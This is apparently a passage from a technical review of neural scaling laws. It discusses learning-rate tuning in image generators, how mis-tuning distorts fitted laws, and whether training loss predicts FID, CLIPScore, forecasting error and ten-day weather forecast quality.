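Chaudhry (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Pathologies of Single-Layer PINNs*, tested whether error is proportional to width^−α, where width is the number of neurons in the network's single layer. Theory suggests that α can be at least 0.5. Chaudhry trained networks 16 to 1,024 neurons wide on four equations and measured the error against the true solution. The measured α was 0.06, with an uncertainty of 0.4, on the simplest equation and ranged from 0 to −0.37 on the three harder ones. A negative α means that wider networks did worse, and at −0.37 doubling the width raises the error by 29 percent. Chaudhry concluded that optimisation was the bottleneck and that a single power law does not describe the results, because the effect of width changed with the difficulty of the equation.

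These networks had only one layer, and Chaudhry trained them all with Adam at the same learning rate. Depth seems to help. In *Validation of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in a One-Dimensional Magnetohydrodynamic Inverse Problem* (2026), which concerns the flow of electrically conducting fluids, the error generally fell as networks became deeper and wider. Sufficiently deep networks reached good accuracy at around 10,000 parameters. The final network had seven layers of 80 neurons, about 39,000 parameters, because no larger network had a much lower error. The gains from size in this study therefore ended with a physics-informed network thousands of times smaller than current weather emulators.

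*Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* (2026), a study of neural networks that plan power grid operation, notes that there is little research on how scaling changes when the loss includes physical constraints. It fits scaling laws in model size and data with and without these constraints, which is the right comparison for separating the effect of the equation term from that of the data.

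### Learning rates that carry over from small models

Careful tuning can keep the training of image generators regular over a wide range of model sizes. At each step, Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. A neuron with 2,048 inputs sums four times as many of these changes as one with 512, so the same learning rate can change its output by up to four times as much. Adding layers has a similar effect, because each layer adds its output to a running total.

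Ge and colleagues wrote rules that correct for both effects in their Chimera models. They tuned one small model with 22 million active parameters, then scaled its settings for each larger one. If a layer has four times as many inputs as the matching layer in the small model, they divide its learning rate by four. If the network has eight times as many layers, they divide each layer's contribution by eight. They apply the rules separately to each part of the network because some parts keep the same width while the rest of the model grows.

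They then trained models at learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.003, for 50,000 steps each. With the rules, the best base learning rate stayed close to 0.001 as model size grew 56-fold, from 20 million to 1.12 billion active parameters, and as depth grew from 4 to 32 layers. At every learning rate, larger models had lower loss than smaller ones.

Under standard settings, with one learning rate for the whole network, the best rate rose from 0.0001 for the smallest model to about 0.0006 for wider ones, and fell as the network became deeper. The fall with depth fits the argument about added outputs, but the rise with width contradicts it, so that argument is not a full explanation. Several runs became unstable. The smallest model's loss shot up at a learning rate of about 0.0004, and the deepest models failed at 0.002. The curves for different sizes also crossed, so whether a larger model looked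 better depended on the learning rate. Mis-tuning also wasted compute. Without the rules, an otherwise similar Chimera model with 2 billion active parameters needed 2.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

Such errors could distort a fitted law. Suppose, for example, that the true floor is zero, the true size exponent is 0.3, and poor tuning adds 0.003 to the loss for every tenfold increase in size.

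| Parameters | Loss with ideal training | Added by poor tuning | Measured loss | Fit with a floor of 0.0135 and an exponent of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 100 million | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 1 billion | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 10 billion | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The measured curve flattens as the models grow, and a power law with a floor matches it to three decimal places, so a researcher who used that fit would report a floor that does not exist and an exponent that is too high. The mistake would become obvious only at about a trillion parameters, where the measured loss starts to rise. Fitting a power law without a floor to the same data would give an exponent that is too low. If training instead failed suddenly above some size, the curve would bend sharply there.

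In Chimera, mis-tuning also distorted the split between model size and data, raising the exponents for model size. Ge and colleagues estimate that a developer who followed the distorted law would build a model about twice the right size after a further thousandfold increase in compute. A possible reason is that the shared learning rate was too low for the large models. A low rate hurts short runs most, so large models would look worse than they should at small budgets and catch up at large ones, making the best size appear to grow too fast.

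Chaudhry's result may have the same problem, because using one learning rate for all widths could make wide networks look worse than they are. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with rules like Chimera's. Rescaling the learning rate for size would not remove the ill-conditioning that the equation term causes, so it might restore only part of the benefit of width.

### Curvature and the scaling exponent

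No study appears to have measured curvature or connectivity across a family of models of increasing size and tested whether those measurements predict the family's scaling exponent. The experiments on phases and physics-informed networks show when training fails. Chimera's experiments show that tuning changes a fitted scaling law, but they did not include landscape measurements. A link between landscape geometry and scaling exponents is therefore plausible but untested.

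Theory comes closer to linking the loss landscape to scaling laws. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) analyses gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss and derives a power law for the loss from the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) derives a scaling law from the spectrum of a network's learned features, and *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) connects different scaling exponents to the spectrum of the trained weights. All three work with simplified models, and the last two do not use the curvature of the loss. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) measures curvature in trained networks, but the exponent it explains describes how quickly the Hessian's eigenvalues shrink and is different from the one in a scaling law.

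*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the optimiser can change the slope. Ramani and Jain trained simple regression models with five optimisers on six kinds of artificial data, and the preconditioned optimisers consistently had steeper scaling exponents. Like the force-field results on network design, this challenges the theory that the data alone determine the exponent. They leave open whether the effect survives in large language models, and cite evidence that the advantage there may shrink with size. If it does survive, text and image exponents could agree partly because both fields widely use Adam.

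## Whether a lower loss means better images, forecasts and simulations

Good tuning helps a training run reach the loss its scaling law predicts, but users judge a model by its pictures or forecasts. The loss is an average over single prediction steps, such as removing noise from one image or forecasting the weather six hours ahead. A finished picture or a ten-day forecast takes dozens of these steps, each starting from the output of the last. Researchers therefore measure quality separately, and several teams have tested whether those measures also follow scaling laws.

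### Measures of image quality

The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A program passes thousands of real and generated images through Inception, an older image-classification network, and records the network's internal features for each image. It summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features, and computes:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

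Here r stands for the real images and g for the generated ones, and a lower value is better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.7 scores 0.09 because its images are too alike, even if each one is excellent. A generator with the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.3 gets the same score. The formula treats the features as normally distributed, which *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes as often untrue. Resizing or compressing the images differently can also change the score.

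CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its caption, and a higher score is better. It uses CLIP, a network trained to produce similar features for a picture and its caption. It does not compare generated images with real ones, so it does not penalise a lack of variety.

Both measures depend on choices made after training. Most image generators use guidance, in which the network predicts the velocity at each step once with the caption and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

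v = v_without + w (v_with − v_without)

A higher guidance scale w makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but also makes them more alike. The training loss does not depend on w.

### Power laws with different best splits

Chickering and colleagues generated 25,000 to 50,000 images from their Abra models for each quality measure. They tuned the guidance scale separately for every model and measure, because the best scale fell as models grew and trained for longer. Comparing the models at one fixed scale would have ranked them wrongly. Every measure followed a power law in compute, in most cases with a floor. Under the fitted laws, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts KID, an image-quality measure related to FID, by about half but lowers the total loss by only 9 percent.

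The best number of tokens per parameter differed between measures. Every measure in the table except CLIPScore is a distance between real and generated images, computed on features from the CLIP, Inception or DINOv2 network. The values in the last column are extrapolated from the fitted trend.

| Measure | Feature network | Best tokens per parameter | Factor by which that ratio changes with 1,000 times the compute |
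|---|---|---|---|
| KDD | DINOv2 | 121 | 0.66 |
| DMMD | DINOv2 | 133 | 0.41 |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 | 0.71 |
| FID | Inception | 182 | 2.3 |
| KID | Inception | 257 | 2.3 |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 | 0.38 |
| Training objective (loss) | none | about 200 | about 1 |

To get the best FID, a developer should increase data faster than model size, but to get the best CLIPScore, they should increase model size faster than data. The difference is modest with ten times the compute, when the best model by FID is 2.8 times as large and trains on 3.6 times as many images, while the best model by CLIPScore is 3.4 times as large and trains on 3.0 times as many. At a thousand times the compute, the best ratio would be about 420 tokens per parameter for FID and 110 for CLIPScore, and the best model by FID would be half the size of the best by CLIPScore. Chickering's team concluded that no single measure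 can define the compute-optimal split between model size and data.

These trends come from at most five model sizes, and they differ more by feature network than by kind of measure. Only the two measures that use Inception have a best ratio that rises with compute, so part of the disagreement may come from Inception's features rather than from what a better generator needs. Another possible reason is that FID rewards variety. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that, for collections of very diverse images, FID correlates more strongly with recall, the share of the real images' variety that a generator covers. Training on more images plausibly improves recall.

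### Recognising images and completing them

A generator also learns features that are useful for recognising images. Chickering and colleagues froze each Abra model and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to label photographs. Accuracy was highest with features from the middle layers and fairly noisy inputs. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was far lower for recognition than for generation, but it rose steadily with compute. They estimate that the two optima meet at about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, about five times the compute of their largest run, with a model of 6 billion parameters.

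Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison with their next-pixel models. To score generation, they had the models fill in the lower half of photographs, then computed a Fréchet distance from DINOv2 features of the completed photographs. For recognition on 32 by 32 pixel images, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.56 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.44. For completion, the exponents were 0.49 and 0.51, respectively.

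They summarise this by saying that data must grow three to five times faster for generation than for recognition, but by their exponents, ten times the compute requires 3.2 times the data for completion and 2.8 times for recognition. The summary better describes the amounts of data, since they project that completion needs 2.5 to 4 times as many images as recognition at budgets from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOPs. Using a single learning rate may have distorted both exponents, but the gap between the tasks is more trustworthy because both were measured on the same trained models.

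Completion quality, like recognition accuracy, matched its forecast at five times the largest amount of compute in the profiles, with a Fréchet distance of 240 against a predicted 244. Longer extrapolations are less reliable. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, projected recognition accuracy rises 11.1 points with each tenfold increase in compute, from 62.7 percent at 10^22 FLOPs to 73.8 percent at 10^23 and 84.9 percent at 10^24. That line would pass 100 percent at about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, so it must flatten before then. The projected Fréchet distance also falls along a straight line and would reach 50 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. A distance of 50 is roughly that between real photographs and the same photographs shrunk to 64 pixels.

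### Whether to judge pre-training by the loss

If each quality measure leads to a different split, a developer has to choose one. Ge and colleagues argue that the diffusion loss is the right measure for pre-training. When the objective and the way of adding noise are fixed, the loss does not depend on the sampling program, the guidance scale or later tuning, all of which can change FID without changing what the model learned in pre-training. They class FID and similar scores as post-training measures. They also compare denoising to next-token prediction, since a model that removes noise step by step predicts coarse structure first and then finer detail.

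Results from the Chimera image generator give some support to the idea that a lower loss means better images. Its developers used the loss scaling laws to choose the final model's size, 2 billion active parameters. It scored 0.82 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, matching the published generators FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image-Turbo. Chimera trained for about 600 GPU-days, compared with about 12,400 for Z-Image-Turbo. But Chimera also has a different design from those models, so this result cannot show how much of the reduction in training compute came from following the loss.

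Losses are comparable between models only if the models use the same image encoder. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) compared generators that used different encoders and found only a weak or moderate correlation between the diffusion loss and the FID of the generated images. A measure computed by decoding blends of similar images had a correlation of almost 0.9 with that FID. A lower loss after a change of encoder is therefore poor evidence of better images, but this does not contradict the argument for Chimera, whose models all share one encoder.

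Loss and image quality can also diverge within a single training run. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), a small study of plankton images, the held-out loss stopped falling after about 100 passes through the data and then rose slowly, while FID kept improving. The training and held-out images were very similar, so a model that copied its training images could also have had a good FID.

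FID also has serious flaws as a measure of image quality. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes a "sign reversal", in which stronger guidance or more sampling steps improve individual pictures but make FID worse. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) found the same conflict in the MeanFlow generator, where the guidance scale with the best FID lowered CLIPScore and PickScore, an estimate of human preferences.

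The best image generators also have FIDs so low that the metric no longer ranks them reliably. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares two recent models with FIDs of 1.24 and 1.48. The model with the lower FID was worse on every other measure, including a Fréchet distance computed from DINOv2 features (213 against 139). According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the top generators now have a better FID than real held-out photographs, although their images can still be told apart from real ones. FID could therefore keep following a smooth power law after it has stopped tracking image quality.

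The loss is the safer measure for choosing between sizes of one model family, because settings chosen later cannot change it. Developers cannot use it to choose an encoder or a guidance scale, so they need several quality measures or human judges for those choices.

### Log loss and percentage error in forecasting

Many forecasting models train on log loss, but users usually care how far off the forecast was. The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the actual value, so a forecast of 90 for a value of 100 is off by 10 percent. Yao and colleagues preferred it to a plain average of errors, in which series with large values would dominate the result.

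In their experiments, log loss fell at nearly the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar series as models grew, while percentage error fell faster on unfamiliar series. Extra data reduced log loss most on familiar series but reduced percentage error most on unfamiliar ones. A developer deciding whether to collect more data for a model that must handle new kinds of series would therefore draw different conclusions from the two measures. Some of the difference may be noise, because the team tested each model on a random tenth of the test data during training. In the model-size experiment they reported the lowest value of each measure, so the two values could come from different checkpoints.

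A poorly chosen loss can hide progress. The forecasting model Chronos divides the range of possible values into bins and predicts which bin comes next. Suppose the true value falls in bin 50, and a model gives that bin a probability of 1 percent. Its log loss is 4.6 whether it put most of the remaining probability on bin 51 or on bin 90, although the first forecast is nearly right and the second is badly wrong. When Yao's team trained Chronos at several sizes, the log loss barely fell as the models grew, but the symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value, improved much as it did for a plain Transformer.

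### Ten-day weather forecasts

Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, reused the network design, data and compute budgets of the six-hour emulators by Subramanian's team, but measured the error of chained forecasts up to 240 hours ahead. They started a forecast every 12 hours throughout the 2018–2022 test period and fitted a separate power law between compute and error at each lead time.

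The fit was almost perfect at six hours. As the forecast distance grew, the exponent moved towards zero, so extra compute improved ten-day forecasts by a smaller percentage than six-hour forecasts. The fit also got worse, reaching its lowest quality at 190 to 200 hours before partly recovering.

Error growth in a chaotic system would produce this weakening. Suppose errors follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, doubling every two days while small and leveling off at the typical difference between two unrelated weather states, which is set to 1. A starting error of 0.04 then grows to 0.57 after ten days, and a starting error of 0.02 grows to 0.40. Halving the starting error cuts the ten-day error by only 31 percent, so a scaling law for the six-hour loss would overstate how much a larger model improves a ten-day forecast.

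The worse fit is harder to interpret. The usual measure of fit, R², compares the scatter of the points with the total fall of the line, so it drops when the line flattens, even if the points are no more scattered. But flattening alone cannot explain why the fit recovered after 200 hours, since the slope was still shrinking then. Kiefer and colleagues suggest that different kinds of error dominate at different forecast distances, and they avoid drawing strong conclusions from the dip.

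Kiefer's team also fitted each of the 71 atmospheric quantities separately. The overall error could follow a power law closely while some quantities departed from it. At long forecast distances, the quantities that fitted poorly against compute included humidity high in the atmosphere, north–south wind near the surface, and the height of several pressure surfaces. The fits against model size held up best. The fits against data failed for low-level north–south wind beyond about 180 hours. A user who needs surface winds a week ahead therefore cannot rely on a law for the average error. The team suggests giving the quantities different weights in the training loss and training with long forecasts in mind. They did not report whether the best split between model size and data changes with forecast distance, which a developer would need to know to plan a model for ten-day forecasts.

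### Language tasks as a comparison

Loss scaling laws have been tested most thoroughly in language models, but these models' scores on individual tasks are much less regular than their loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre's group. It tested whether performance was linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. The fit was close for 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

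The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues found that, at a given loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama text collection did better on a question-answering test than models trained on the C4 collection, but the order reversed when the loss was measured on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and the trends differed between the studies for three of them. One of the three, a test of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

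The loss is still useful in language. Lourie's team cites several studies in which models with the same pre-training loss tended to perform alike, even when they differed in size or amount of data. But irregular results were common, and the team advises checking each task before extrapolating.

All of Abra's image measures followed power laws, so they look more regular than language tasks. The comparison is uneven, though, because FID and CLIPScore summarise thousands of pictures and improve gradually, while a language task may test one specific ability that small models lack. Neither Abra's developers nor Yan's team fitted a scaling law to a test of a specific ability in generation, such as drawing the right number of objects. Results on such a test could be as irregular as those on language tasks.
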